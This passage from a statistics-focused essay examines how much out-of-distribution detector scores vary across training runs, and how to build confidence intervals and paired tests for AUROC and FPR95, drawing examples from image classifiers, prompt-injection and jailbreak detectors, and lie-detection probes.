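It also divided each feature vector by its length before measuring distances, and Fang and colleagues call this normalization the key to the detector. Normalization might explain the steadiness, since it removes variation in the overall size of the features. Szyc and colleagues ran the local outlier factor with Euclidean distance, which depends on vector length, and with cosine distance, which doesn't. The cosine version had a slightly smaller standard deviation in three of five comparisons and a slightly larger one in the other two, which suggests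 that vector length doesn't cause most of the instability. But Szyc and colleagues' ResNets also had far more layers than Fang and colleagues' and a different training schedule, and either difference could explain the contrast. Settling the question would require scoring nearest neighbors with and without normalization on the same set of networks.

Normalizing during training may sometimes reduce this variation more. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logit vector inside the loss function, had standard deviations of only 0.08 points on near-OOD data and 0.06 points on far-OOD data. But on CIFAR-100, its far-OOD standard deviation was 1.26 points.

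### How typical are spreads this large?

The standard deviations in OpenOOD v1.5 are mostly much smaller. Among the twenty post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, the median standard deviation over three runs was 0.56 points on near-OOD data, and on ImageNet-200 it was about 0.2. Some detectors varied much more, such as OpenGAN, which has to train its own network to tell normal features from abnormal ones. Its standard deviations on CIFAR-10 were 7.68 points on near-OOD data and 15.51 on far-OOD data.

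Much of the apparent disagreement with the two earlier studies comes from averaging. Each score in the OpenOOD table is a mean over several OOD sets, and a network that gives a detector a low score on one set often gives it a typical score on the others. In Fang and colleagues' results, the energy detector's standard deviation over ten networks was 3.5 points on SVHN alone, but 0.9 points for the average over all five OOD sets. The second figure happens to match the 0.92 that Zhang and colleagues report for energy on far-OOD data. For nearest neighbors, the standard deviation was 1.8 points on SVHN and 0.5 for the average.

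Averaging a detector's results over several OOD test sets is reasonable if the claim is about average performance on those sets. But it makes the detector look too stable to readers who care about one kind of OOD input, because the spread between training runs on that kind alone may be three or four times as large.

Three runs can also miss occasional failures. In the iSUN example, two of the ten networks were much worse than the rest. A random three of those ten would have a 47% chance of including neither, which would give a high mean with a modest ±. I therefore think the OpenOOD figures show the usual spread fairly well but are a poor guide to the worst case.

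More training data may reduce the spread. Fang and colleagues found their ImageNet-1K networks more consistent than their CIFAR-10 ones and suggested that the larger training set, 1.28 million images against 50,000, might be the reason. The drop in the OpenOOD medians between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 is consistent with this. A detector's results can still vary widely on a large dataset, however. Fang and colleagues trained five DenseNet-121s on ImageNet-1K, with accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%, and tested RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of an image's feature matrix before computing the energy score. With iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as the OOD set, RankFeat's FPR95 ranged from 46.58% to 84.70%, while the plain energy score's ranged from 52.86% to 60.92%. RankFeat's FPR95 was 14 points lower than energy's on one network and 31 points higher on another.

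Few papers contain evidence of this kind for ImageNet-1K because producing it takes a lot of computing time. In one study, each DenseNet took 61 hours to train on four GPUs, and each of the three vision transformers took 138 hours on eight.

To reduce this variation, Fang and colleagues average the features or logits of several networks before computing the score. Averaging four DenseNets lowered RankFeat's mean FPR95 on iNaturalist from 63.06% to 40.92% and its standard deviation from 13.98 to 5.41 points. The 5.41-point figure is probably too low, because it comes from three random choices of four networks out of the same five, and any two different choices share three networks. The averaged detector also takes four times as much computation to run, and its stability is weak evidence about the single-network version that most papers evaluate.

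### Choices other than the seed

Researchers make many decisions that barely affect accuracy and that papers may not report. Szyc and colleagues varied four of them.

Detector scores can depend on when training stops. In networks saved after every epoch (one full pass over the training data), accuracy was almost flat late in training, but AUROC on SVHN kept moving up and down, enough to change the order of some detectors. Scores were much steadier with the other CIFAR dataset as the OOD set.

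Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, found a more systematic effect in text classifiers. They fine-tuned three pretrained language models on four datasets with three seeds each and tested the detectors at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 steps. The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps and showed no overfitting at 20,000. Detection nevertheless got worse with longer training in every case except Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, one of the three models. The damage was greater in the false positive rate than in AUROC. More seeds would not remove an effect like this, because every run that stops late would share it. (The ± values in their main tables, such as 97.0 ± 4.0 for their own detector, pool datasets, models and stopping points along with seeds, so they don't measure variation between runs.)

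Szyc and colleagues merged the training and test images and split them again at random ten times. For MobileNet with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the performance of maximum softmax probability had a standard deviation of 7.79 points across the new splits, compared with 0.35 when only the seed changed. For nearest neighbors, the standard deviation was almost the same in both cases, at 1.52 and 1.53 points. The original explanation also does not predict this result, in which new splits made the output-based detector less stable but not the feature-based one.

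On the ResNets, the nearest-neighbor detector varied much less than in the seed experiment, with a standard deviation of 3.13 points on SVHN. But these ResNets averaged 94.41% accuracy, 1.7 points above those in the seed experiment. That gap is six times the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds, so something besides the split probably differed between the two experiments.

The maximum logit detector had AUROCs of 88.99%, 80.05% and 70.13% on SVHN with three public implementations of ResNet, all with accuracies near 93% or 94%. The comparison used one network per implementation, so it mixes the effect of the code with the effect of the training run. For the maximum logit, the code is the more likely cause, because the standard deviation of its AUROC over ten seeds was only 1.51 points. The nearest-neighbor detector's AUROC differed by less than five points between implementations,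 and seeds alone could easily have produced that difference.

**Data augmentation**, which alters training images by, for example, cropping or rotating them, changed accuracy as well as detection, so it is less of a hidden factor. On a network trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, the energy detector's AUROC on SVHN was 29.08%, far below chance, while maximum softmax probability reached 88.62% on the same network. A shift common to all the logits could explain this gap, because it would change the energy score but not the softmax probabilities.

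### Thresholds can move more than AUROC

Errors at a single threshold can vary far more between runs than AUROC does. Across Fang and colleagues' ten ResNet-18s, which differ only in their seed, the nearest-neighbor detector's AUROC on SVHN ranged from 89.4% to 94.4%. Its FPR95, the share of SVHN images it wrongly accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, ranged from 36.9% to 71.2%.

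The threshold can be even less stable. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained each prompt-injection detector with five random seeds. After each run, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the highest F1 on validation data. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are attacks and the share of attacks that the detector flags. For a detector built on the language model DeBERTa, the five chosen thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. For one built on DistilBERT, a smaller model, they ranged from 0.112 to 0.664. F1 on test data from the same distribution still agreed to within about 0.002 across seeds.

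These facts are compatible if the detector gives almost every familiar prompt a score very close to 0 or 1. Nearly any threshold in between then separates the two groups equally well, so the selected threshold depends on a handful of validation prompts. That choice affects how the detector classifies new prompts with intermediate scores.

Shire and Kim tested this with 872 harmless prompts about security topics from public collections. Even at the most favorable threshold for each run, the false positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and 27.7% for DistilBERT, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Sampling error from using 872 prompts could contribute at most about 1.5 points to either standard deviation. As with the ResNets and the house numbers, runs that performed almost identically on familiar data differed substantially on data from other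 sources.

A simpler detector in the same study, a logistic regression on word frequencies, reached the same solution and the same threshold of 0.518 with every seed. Despite this repeatability, it was not a good detector, because its false positive rate on those prompts was 24.1%. For the two neural detectors, a threshold tuned on one run may not suit the next, so a team that retrains its detector has to tune the threshold again.

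## Confidence intervals for one detector

A detector's score on one trained network needs a different confidence interval from its average score across retrained networks, and papers often report one interval where readers expect the other.

### AUROC on a fixed network

With the network fixed, the only source of error is the finite test set of $m$ ID and $n$ OOD inputs. Dividing by the number of pairs would make the standard error far too small, because many pairs share an input. Adding up the resulting correlations gives

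$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A)=\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}.$$

Here $A$ is the true AUROC, $Q_1$ is the probability that two random ID inputs both outscore one random OOD input, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random ID input outscores two random OOD inputs. In 1982, Hanley and McNeil proposed $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$, which are exact if both groups of scores follow exponential distributions. These formulas let a reader calculate a standard error from a reported AUROC and the sizes of the two test sets.

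For an AUROC of 90% with 200 inputs of each kind, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from 86.9% to 93.1%. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, the interval extends only 0.4 points either side.

Hanley and McNeil's formula reproduces the bootstrap interval for a detector tested in *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026). The detector uses a generative model to map each image to noise and then checks whether the noise looks Gaussian. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as the ID set and 26,032 SVHN images as the OOD set, its AUROC was 0.946, and both methods give an interval of 0.943 to 0.949. Some of that agreement is luck, because the formula's exponential assumption treats the two groups differently, and swapping their roles shrinks the half-width from 0.32 to 0.22 points.

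DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson removed the assumption in 1988. Their method needs the individual scores:

1. For each ID input, find the share of OOD inputs that it outscores.
2. For each OOD input, find the share of ID inputs that outscore it.
3. Take the sample variance of each list, divide it by the length of that list, and add the two results.
4. The square root is the standard error.

The first worked example of AUROC has ID scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and OOD scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The ID shares are 1, 1 and 2/3, and the OOD shares are 2/3, 1 and 1. Each set of shares has a variance of 1/27, so the standard error is $\sqrt{1/81+1/81}=0.157$. The AUROC is 0.89 and the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 1.20, although no AUROC can exceed 1.

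Even with many more than six inputs, the interval can extend past 1 when the AUROC is near 1. At 0.99 with 100 inputs of each kind, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of 0.976 to 1.004. A common fix is to build the interval for $\log(A/(1-A))$, where $A$ is the AUROC, and convert the endpoints back. The standard error of this quantity is roughly that of $A$ divided by $A(1-A)$. The resulting interval is 0.960 to 0.998. It extends further below 0.99 than above it, as it should, because there is more room for error below.

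No repair of this kind works when the detector separates the test inputs perfectly. Every share in DeLong's lists is then 1, so the estimated standard error is zero however small the test set was. A cruder argument still gives a lower bound on the AUROC. Randomly matching 50 ID inputs with 50 different OOD inputs makes 50 independent pairs. If the true AUROC were below $0.05^{1/50}=0.942$, the detector would order all 50 pairs correctly less than 5% of the time. A perfect score on 50 inputs of each kind is therefore good evidence that the AUROC is above 94%, but rather weak evidence that it is above 99%.

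### The stratified bootstrap

The bootstrap uses simulation instead of the formula. It treats the observed test inputs as a stand-in for the population and measures how much the score varies between samples drawn from them. A stratified bootstrap samples the ID and OOD inputs separately, so the number of each stays fixed.

1. Draw $m$ ID scores from the $m$ observed ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
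2. Draw $n$ OOD scores in the same way.
3. Compute the AUROC of the drawn scores.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and sort the results.
5. Report the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

This method takes little computing time because the network has already scored every input. It also works for measures that have no convenient formula, and the interval can't extend above 1.

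The bootstrap shares the other weaknesses of DeLong's method. If the detector makes no errors, every resample also has an AUROC of 1, and the interval has zero width. With few inputs, the sample may miss hard cases that resampling can't add, so the intervals tend to be too narrow. An interval can also appear to have zero width only because of rounding. Bomatter and colleagues report 0.999 [.999, .999] for one baseline, but with tens of thousands of test images the true width is a few ten-thousandths, which a fourth decimal would have shown.

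### FPR95 has two errors

FPR95 needs a threshold, and the researcher estimates that threshold from ID inputs. Another sample of ID inputs would put it somewhere else. Another sample of OOD inputs would then change the count of mistakes. If $F$ is the true FPR95, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{F})\approx\frac{F(1-F)}{n}+r^2\,\frac{0.05\times0.95}{m},$$

where $r$ is the number of points by which FPR changes when the share of accepted ID inputs changes by one point. The first term is the counting error and the second is the threshold error.

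In the earlier example, the threshold came from 100 ID inputs, and 58 of 200 OOD inputs scored above it, for an FPR95 of 29%. The counting error is $\sqrt{0.29\times0.71/200}$, or 3.2 points. The share of ID inputs that the threshold actually accepts has a standard error of 2.2 points. If both groups of scores follow normal curves of equal width, the ratio of OOD to ID score density at this threshold, $r$, is 3.3. The threshold error is therefore 7.2 points, and adding the two errors in quadrature gives a total of 7.9 points.

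Treating the threshold as known would give an interval of 29% ± 6 points, but the interval should be about ± 15 points. Under the same normal curves, the standard error of the AUROC would be less than two points. Bigger test sets shrink both the counting error and the threshold error, but the threshold error remains larger. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and an FPR95 of 50%, the counting error is 0.5 points and the threshold error is 0.8 points.

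A bootstrap for FPR95 must recompute the threshold in every resample. Keeping the original threshold is correct only for estimating the error rate of a system whose threshold is fixed.

The problem is worse at the low false-alarm rates that papers on malicious prompts use. A 1% threshold set on 200 benign prompts flags the two highest-scoring ones, so those two prompts determine the threshold. If the detector flags everything that scores at least as high as the second of them, the true false-alarm rate lies between 0.12% and 2.8% in 95% of such samples. At a million benign prompts a day, that is about 1,200 to 28,000 false alarms. Replacing one of the two prompts can also change the share of attacks caught, and an interval based only on the number of attacks would not reflect this variation. Estimating a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 benign prompts.

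### The interval over training runs

Everything so far concerns one network. For an average over retraining, each run contributes one score. With $R$ independent runs, a mean of $\bar x$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the interval is

$$\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt R}.$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. It is larger than 1.96 because $s$ is itself an estimate, and a poor one when there are few runs.

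| Runs | $t$ | Half-width in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |

OpenOOD v1.5 reports 87.58 ± 0.46% for the energy detector on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, where the ± is a standard deviation over three runs. The 95% interval for the long-run mean is 87.58 ± 1.14%, so a reader who reads the printed ± as a 95% interval underestimates the uncertainty by a factor of 2.5.

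Ten runs give a much narrower confidence interval if the detector is stable. On Szyc and colleagues' ten ResNets, with SVHN as the OOD set, the interval is 85.0% to 86.5% for maximum softmax probability but 66.2% to 87.5% for nearest neighbors.

These intervals are for the mean of many runs. The range for a single new score, which matters to someone training one more network, extends $t\,s\sqrt{1+1/R}$ either side of the mean, or 2.37 standard deviations after ten runs. This range is 83.2% to 88.4% for maximum softmax probability and 42% to 112% for nearest neighbors. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the second range suggests that the nearest-neighbor scores don't follow a normal distribution.

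When a few runs fail badly, an interval for the median is safer. With ten runs, the range from the second-lowest score to the second-highest contains the true median 98% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. For Fang and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector on iSUN, the interval starts at the second-lowest AUROC, 75.5%, and would start there even if the worst run had scored 10%. However, the interval gives little information about how often such failures happen.

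### Why bootstrapping three runs misleads

The bootstrap can resample runs as well as inputs, seemingly without assuming a normal curve, but with only three runs its 95% percentile interval is just the range from the lowest run to the highest. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs from three with replacement, and one of them takes the lowest run three times. That outcome has a probability of 3.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the interval is the lowest run. By the same argument, the upper end is the highest run.

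The range from the lowest to the highest run misses the true median whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. Each run is equally likely to fall above or below the median, so this happens with probability $2\times(1/2)^3=25\%$. The range therefore covers the median 75% of the time, although it is labelled a 95% interval. For runs of 89.2%, 90.0% and 90.8%, the range is 89.2% to 90.8%, while the t interval is 88.0% to 92.0%. For any three runs, the t interval is between 2.5 and 2.9 times as wide as the range.

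A fourth run helps only a little. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find waste in photographs, using four seeds per setting. The network locates objects, so it is not a detector in the sense used here, but the same statistics apply. They computed their intervals from all 256 possible resamples of the four runs. With real photographs only, the mean precision score was 0.691, with an interval of 0.665 to 0.722. The resampled means of four runs have a standard deviation of 0.43$s$, so a percentile interval extends roughly 0.85$s$ either side of the mean, about half as far as the 1.59$s$ of the t interval. Behbahani and colleagues warn that their intervals describe agreement among these runs and leave out the uncertainty from a test set of 31 photographs.

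The t interval assumes that results are normally distributed across runs, and three or four runs are too few to check this. But the interval is at least wide when there is little evidence.

### Grouped inputs

The formulas for a fixed network treat test inputs as independent. Prompts from one attack method often aren't, since a detector that misses one of them will probably miss most of the others. If the inputs come in groups of $g$ and two results from the same group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is $1+(g-1)\rho$ times what it would be if all the results were independent.

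Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built Persist-3, a detector for new attack families (groups of prompts made by one method) in a stream of jailbreak prompts. It compares each prompt's internal representation in the target model with those of every known family. It then averages the evidence against each family over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching family fits badly three times in a row. The researchers tested it by holding out each of eleven families in turn.

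In one version of the test, Persist-3 caught the switch to the unseen family in 46.7% of the 1,835 streams that had one. If the streams were independent, the interval would be about ± 2.3 points. Qian and colleagues instead resampled the eleven families, keeping each family's results together, and got an interval of 35.2% to 62.3%, which is six times as wide. With about 167 streams per family, a correlation of only 0.2 between results from the same family would be enough to widen the interval that much.

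Such a correlation is plausible because the detection rate depended mostly on the family. Across the eleven families, the rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance between the unseen family and the nearest known one. More streams from the same families would have provided almost no information about the next new family.

They used the same method to measure how much Persist-3 adds to MTK, an existing jailbreak defense. They replayed stored streams containing 1,729 successful attacks, drawn from the test prompts of the known families and ten held-out ones. Adding Persist-3 raised the share of attacks stopped by 7.4 points on average. Resampling the ten held-out families 5,000 times gave an interval of 3.3 to 11.8 points. Treating the 1,729 attacks as independent would have given a narrower interval of roughly 6.2 to 8.6 points, and some of those attacks may be repeats, because the same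 prompt could appear in several streams.

Ten groups are still few for a percentile bootstrap. Its interval is typically about 18% narrower than a t interval over ten group averages, because it omits the larger multiplier of the t distribution and a small correction to the variance. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than Qian and colleagues report.

On a second split of the data, Persist-3 raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 streams from a single known family, a rate of 0.41%. The reported upper bound of 0.70% comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial distribution and suits rare events. But the method assumes independent streams, and these streams reuse prompts and families, so the bound is probably too low.

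### Nested runs

Runs can be grouped too. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to recognize lies by four open language models. The probes used the text of a reply and, in some conditions, the model's internal signals. The researchers drew the data eight times, changing which statements went into training and testing. For each draw, they trained the probe with eight seeds, which changed its starting weights and the units randomly switched off during training. Each setting had 64 runs, eight for each draw.

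The 64 runs contain only eight draws of the data. If a draw puts easy statements in the test set, all eight of its probes score higher. Goyal and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROC over the eight probes in each draw and computed a t interval from the eight averages. They report that treating all 64 runs as independent would have narrowed the interval by a median factor of 2.1 across 1,120 settings.

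Their typical spreads explain the factor. The median standard deviation was 0.71 points between data draws and 0.81 between probe seeds. Eight averages with a standard deviation of 0.71 give a half-width of $0.84\times0.71=0.6$ points. Treating 64 runs with the same two spreads as independent would give about 0.26.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow for new statements. All eight draws split the same 482 statements into 337 for training and 145 for testing, so any two training sets shared about 70% of their statements. This makes the draws less independent than the t interval assumes.

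### A two-level bootstrap over runs and inputs

A claim about both retraining and new inputs needs an interval that includes both. The scores from the usual benchmark form a table with one row per run and one column per input. The bootstrap resamples rows and columns:

1. Draw $R$ runs from the $R$ available, with replacement.
2. Draw $m$ ID inputs and $n$ OOD inputs, with replacement.
3. Compute the AUROC of every drawn run on those same drawn inputs, and average the results.
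4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5% and 97.5% points.

Sellam and colleagues used this kind of procedure in their work on BERT. If the inputs come in groups, step 2 draws whole groups.

All runs in a repetition must use the same drawn inputs. Suppose the between-run standard deviation is 0.63 points, the test-sampling error is 0.3 points and there are five runs. The correct standard error is $\sqrt{0.40/5+0.09}=0.41$ points. Drawing new inputs for each run would also divide the second term by five and give 0.31 points, which wrongly treats each run as having its own test set.

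With three or five runs, step 1 inherits the weakness of bootstrapping a few runs. A better method then is to bootstrap only the inputs, with all the runs kept, and call the resulting standard error $u$. The combined standard error is $\sqrt{s^2/R+u^2}$, and a standard approximation gives the degrees of freedom for $t$ as

$$(R-1)\left(1+\frac{u^2}{s^2/R}\right)^2.$$

In the example, there are 18 degrees of freedom, so $t$ is 2.10 and the interval is ± 0.87 points, compared with ± 0.79 from the runs alone. The interval is slightly too wide because the spread between runs already includes some chance agreement between particular networks and particular test inputs.

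### What recent papers report

Papers from 2026 report all of these quantities, often in the same format. Bomatter and colleagues trained only one generative model per dataset for their main results, so their intervals do not reflect variation between training runs.

*OOD-RL-Bench*, which tests detectors on software agents that learn by trial and error, uses one trained agent and 20 episodes for each kind of fault. It reports the mean and standard deviation over episodes, and its bootstrap resamples whole episodes. Episodes are the right unit to resample because each has up to 334 time steps after the fault begins, and neighboring steps are strongly related. With 20 episodes, the standard deviation is about 4.5 times the standard error of the mean.

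Some tables have no ±. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) list AUROCs to three decimals for twelve dataset pairs. They mention multiple random seeds elsewhere, but the table doesn't give the number of seeds or the spread across them. Their detector uses an existing image generator without further training, so unless they also retrained the generator, a new seed would change only the random noise in the scoring. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the detector's AUROC was 0.876. Even with 10,000 test images from each dataset, the standard error from test sampling could be as large as 0.003, which would make the third decimal nearly meaningless.

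| Paper | Spread reported | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomatter and colleagues | 95% bootstrap interval | test inputs | trained model |
| Behbahani and colleagues | 95% bootstrap interval | four training runs | 31 test photographs |
| *OOD-RL-Bench* | standard deviation; bootstrap intervals for some measures | 20 episodes | trained agent |
| Qian and colleagues | 95% bootstrap interval | ten or eleven attack families | set of target models |
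| Goyal and colleagues | 95% t interval; standard deviation shown separately | eight data draws; eight probe seeds | language model |
| Javid and colleagues | none in the main table | not stated there | not stated there |

The number at the center of the interval also needs a definition, because it can be either the mean or the best of several runs. Goyal and colleagues' line plots show the mean of 64 runs, but their contour plots show the best of the 64 on the test set. For one model, with only the reply text available, the mean AUROC was 0.777 and the best was 0.806. The best score also tends to rise with the number of runs, so it isn't comparable between papers that used different numbers of runs.

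A ± is usable only if the caption defines it and, if it is an interval, names the method. The caption also has to give the number of independent units, specify whether they are runs, inputs, episodes or attack families, and state what a new seed changed and what stayed the same. *OOD-RL-Bench* asks authors to name the interval method for every measure they report, which would provide part of this information.

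A sufficient caption might read: "AUROC in percent, mean ± standard deviation over five training runs. Each run retrained the classifier with new starting weights and a new data order. All runs used the same 10,000 ID and 26,032 OOD test images." With this caption, a reader can multiply the standard deviation by 1.24 to get the half-width of the 95% interval over runs, and can approximate the test-sampling error with Hanley and McNeil's formula.

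## Comparing two detectors on the same networks and inputs

Separate confidence intervals for two detectors often don't show which one is better. When both detectors were run on the same networks and inputs, it is better to subtract detector B's score from detector A's on each network and analyze these paired differences.

If the two scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ over training runs and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

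$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B .$$

The last term is the reduction in variance from pairing. Suppose each detector's score has a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.41 points if the detectors are tested on unrelated networks, but 0.45 points if they share networks and their scores have a correlation of 0.9. Pairing therefore cuts the variance to a tenth, so one paired run gives the same precision as ten unpaired runs.

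Pairing helps much less when one detector's scores vary far more than the other's, because the standard deviation of the difference can't fall below $|\sigma_A-\sigma_B|$. On the ten ResNets that Szyc and colleagues tested on SVHN, the standard deviation was 14.89 points for nearest neighbors and 1.09 for maximum softmax probability. The standard deviation of their difference would be 14.93 points if the scores were uncorrelated and 13.80 if they were perfectly correlated.

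### Sharing a network and sharing a seed

Pairing helps when comparing post-hoc detectors because they can be applied to the same network. If one training run gives images of house numbers unusually low logits, every detector that uses the logits benefits. Detectors that need their own training may share only a seed number, and pairing by seed usually helps much less.

Using the same seeds for both sides of a comparison can make it much more precise in some programs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared simulated economies with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Across seeds, the correlations between results with and without the basic income ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the effect was −0.039, with an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 when the runs were paired by seed and −0.097 to 0.018 when they were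 not. Sharma suggests that the seed may have largely determined which of a few tax regimes each simulation settled into. Sharma also warns that other systems may lack this correlation, and that pairing reduces precision when the correlation is negative.

Two programs with the same seed can also use different random numbers for the same step, because one extra draw in either program shifts all its later draws. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) found weaker correlations in a simulation of births and maternal deaths with a single seeded stream than with random numbers matched event by event.

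Neural network training has the same problem. Behbahani and colleagues used the same four seeds for each of their seven main training sets, and noted that the runs still followed different paths. In five of the six paired comparisons they report, the interval for the difference is wider than it would be for independent runs with the same spreads. For example, the intervals for training with and without 25% synthetic images are 0.038 and 0.057 wide. If the runs were independent, the interval for the difference would be about 0.07 wide, but the paired interval is 0.094 wide. Four seeds are too few to establish a negative correlation, but I see no sign here that matching the seeds helped.

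Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom. With three runs of each detector, the t multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 without pairing and 4.30 with it. If both detectors' results vary equally across runs, pairing typically narrows the interval only when the correlation between their results is above about 0.58. With ten runs, a correlation of about 0.14 is enough.

### Energy against maximum logit

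Szyc and colleagues tested ten ResNets with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. The mean AUROC was 87.77 ± 0.42% for energy and 87.74 ± 0.42% for maximum logit. The 95% confidence intervals for the long-run means, 87.47% to 88.07% and 87.44% to 88.04%, overlap almost completely, and an unpaired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.87.

Yet energy ranked above maximum logit on all ten networks. The two-sided sign test assumes that each detector is equally likely to win on any network, which gives a probability of $2/2^{10}$, or 0.002, that one or the other would win all ten.

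The published figures imply a correlation of at least 0.95 between the two detectors. After allowing for rounding, the ten differences are all positive and average at most 0.04 points, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.13. A high correlation is expected because the two scores are almost the same function. Energy minus the maximum logit equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the maximum softmax probability, so the scores differ by only 0.01 for an image with $p=0.99$.

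Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two detectors perform equally well, even when their scores are independent. With equal standard errors, two 95% intervals just touch when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 standard errors is enough for p = 0.05.

The example also shows that a small p-value can accompany a tiny difference. A lead of 0.03 points means that energy correctly orders about three more pairs in every 10,000 than maximum logit does. The gap between the best and worst seeds was more than forty times as large, at 1.29 points for energy and 1.28 for maximum logit.

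Energy again beat maximum logit in all ten runs when Szyc and colleagues redrew the split between training and test images, so its lead doesn't depend on one set of CIFAR-10 test images. But on ten MobileNets with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, maximum logit scored higher every time, averaging 77.73% to Energy's 77.63%. The p-value of 0.002 is therefore evidence that Energy's lead would hold for new seeds, but not for other networks or datasets.

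### Tests over training runs

Suppose detector A leads B by 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 points on five networks. Four common tests give these two-sided p-values:

| Test | Information used | Assumption if neither detector is better | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | mean and standard deviation | differences are normal with mean zero | 0.016 |
| Sign test | number of wins | each detector is equally likely to win | 0.0625 |
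| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | signs, and ranks of the sizes | differences are symmetric around zero | 0.0625 |
| Sign-flip test | signs and sizes | differences are symmetric around zero | 0.0625 |

All four also assume that the runs are independent.

The **paired t-test** divides the mean difference by its standard error, here 0.4/0.1 = 4.0, and compares the result with the t distribution for four degrees of freedom. The **Wilcoxon test** ranks the differences by absolute size, adds up the ranks of the positive ones and compares that sum with the sums that random signs would produce. The **sign-flip test** uses the actual sizes of the differences instead of their ranks. It computes the mean for every combination of plus and minus signs, and its p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

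With $R$ runs there are $2^R$ combinations of signs. If A wins every run, only the all-plus and all-minus combinations are as extreme as the data, so the two-sided p-value is $2/2^R$. That is 0.25 for three runs, 0.125 for four, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. With fewer than six runs, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, however large A's lead is. A one-sided test halves these values, so five runs would be enough, but it is valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the results.

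When there are many runs, software usually samples the possible rearrangements at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 draws and adds one to both the count of extreme draws and the total so that the p-value can't be zero. When few rearrangements are possible, the paper uses the test only to support a minimum effect size criterion fixed in advance.

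Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained image and text classifiers with three shared seeds and required a sign-flip p-value below 0.05 before claiming an improvement. No improvement could have passed, because an exact two-sided sign-flip test on three differences cannot give a p-value below 0.25. In one text experiment, accuracy rose by 1.03 points on average, and the sign-flip p-value was 0.24, slightly below 0.25 because of random sampling. An unpaired t-test gave 0.003, and a paired t-test on the three differences, roughly reconstructed from the published figures, gives about 0.02.

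Du intends the rule to prevent overclaiming. I think it does this poorly at three seeds, since it rejects every claim regardless of the evidence. Du also says the protocol can detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but at five the two-sided test's p-value still can't fall below 0.0625.

The t-test reaches smaller p-values because it assumes the differences follow a normal curve, which assigns probabilities to differences much larger than any in the sample. If they don't follow that curve, the test can favor the wrong detector. Suppose A leads by 0.3 to 0.5 points on 90% of networks and trails by 4 points on the rest, so that B is slightly better on average. There is a 59% chance that five runs will include none of the networks where A trails, and the t-test will then almost always find A significantly better. The sign-flip test can also favor A, because it assumes symmetric differences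 and these aren't symmetric. Ten runs have a 35% chance of including none of those networks, in which case the test gives p = 0.002 in A's favor.

When a failure appears in the sample, the tests can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose A wins nine runs by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 points, and loses the tenth by 6. The sign test gives p = 0.02 in A's favor because A usually wins. But A's mean difference is −0.15 points, and the sign-flip test gives p = 1. Wilcoxon's test gives p = 0.08. Researchers should therefore decide whether to test the typical run or the average before they see the results, and publish every run's difference.

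### Tests on one fixed network

When the network is fixed, the standard error is computed across inputs instead of runs. DeLong's method starts from each input's share of correctly ordered pairs. To compare two detectors, it subtracts each input's share under B from its share under A, then computes the standard error from these differences as before. The difference in AUROC divided by this standard error is then compared with the normal curve.

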